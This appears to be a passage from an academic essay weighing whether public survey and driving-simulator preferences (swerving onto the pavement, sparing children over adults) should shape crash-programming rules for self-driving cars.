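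### Should the majority decide?

One practical reason to take these answers seriously, whether or not the public is right about ethics, is that self-driving cars can't prevent crashes if people refuse to use them or share the road with them. Bonnefon and colleagues worry that requiring cars to sacrifice their passengers could deter so many buyers that more people would die overall.

The argument doesn't clearly favour either kind of rule, though, when an empty car must hit six pedestrians or one. People approve of a car that swerves into one pedestrian to save ten, but they also seem to accept emergency braking as a default. These surveys don't establish that either rule would lead many people to reject self-driving cars.

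Another reason is that moral arguments often start from judgements about cases. Bergmann and colleagues appeal to Rawls's idea of *reflective equilibrium*, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit. On this view, a principle that conflicts with nearly everyone's judgement needs a strong defence. Bergmann and colleagues don't claim that a rule is right because most people follow it.

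Most of Bergmann and colleagues' participants drove onto the pavement without being told to. This creates some difficulty for Lawlor, who expects people to find driving onto the pavement especially bad, and for Hübner and White, who expect the public to prefer a rule that spares the uninvolved. Lawlor can fairly reply that *Follow the Leader* explains how everyone got where they are, while the simulator left this out. But that reply implies that the pavement alone affects people's judgements less than Lawlor suggests.

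A bystander who stayed out of the road can still complain of unfairness, even if 92 percent of drivers in a simulator would have made the same choice as the car. Participants who imagined being on the pavement didn't consent to anything by doing so. Mayer and colleagues mention research in which people became more willing to save the larger number after reasoning as if they didn't know which victim they would be. This shows that the reasoning behind the contract argument can persuade people, but it doesn't solve the argument's problem with people who rarely step into the road.

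In the same simulator, about 90 percent of participants spared a child over an adult, and 72 percent spared an adult over an elderly person. German law forbids cars to choose by age, so anyone who wants to program the majority's choice about the pavement needs a reason to follow that majority but not the equally large one that spared the child.

One possible reason is that the preference about age is less stable. Only 59 percent of Paulo and colleagues' participants chose to save the younger person when they could pick an impartial rule instead, and two of the three people in Saarinen's group who had the preference gave it up once they had to defend it. It is unclear whether the preference for driving onto the pavement would survive the same tests. Saarinen's five participants didn't change their minds about it, but most of them had opposed driving onto the pavement from the start.

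Kallioinen and colleagues stress that answers to simplified dilemmas shouldn't be the basis for legal or ethical rules. Tolmeijer and colleagues think people will never agree on the right manoeuvre, and propose asking them which kinds of behaviour they find unacceptable. That seems a better question for crash programming, because we can't tell from a 90 percent approval rate whether the other 10 percent would be mildly disappointed or outraged. It would also make sense to ask it after describing two versions of a crash in detail, one in which the car braked and hit six people and one in which it drove onto the pavement and hit one, since the public would first hear about the rule after a real crash.
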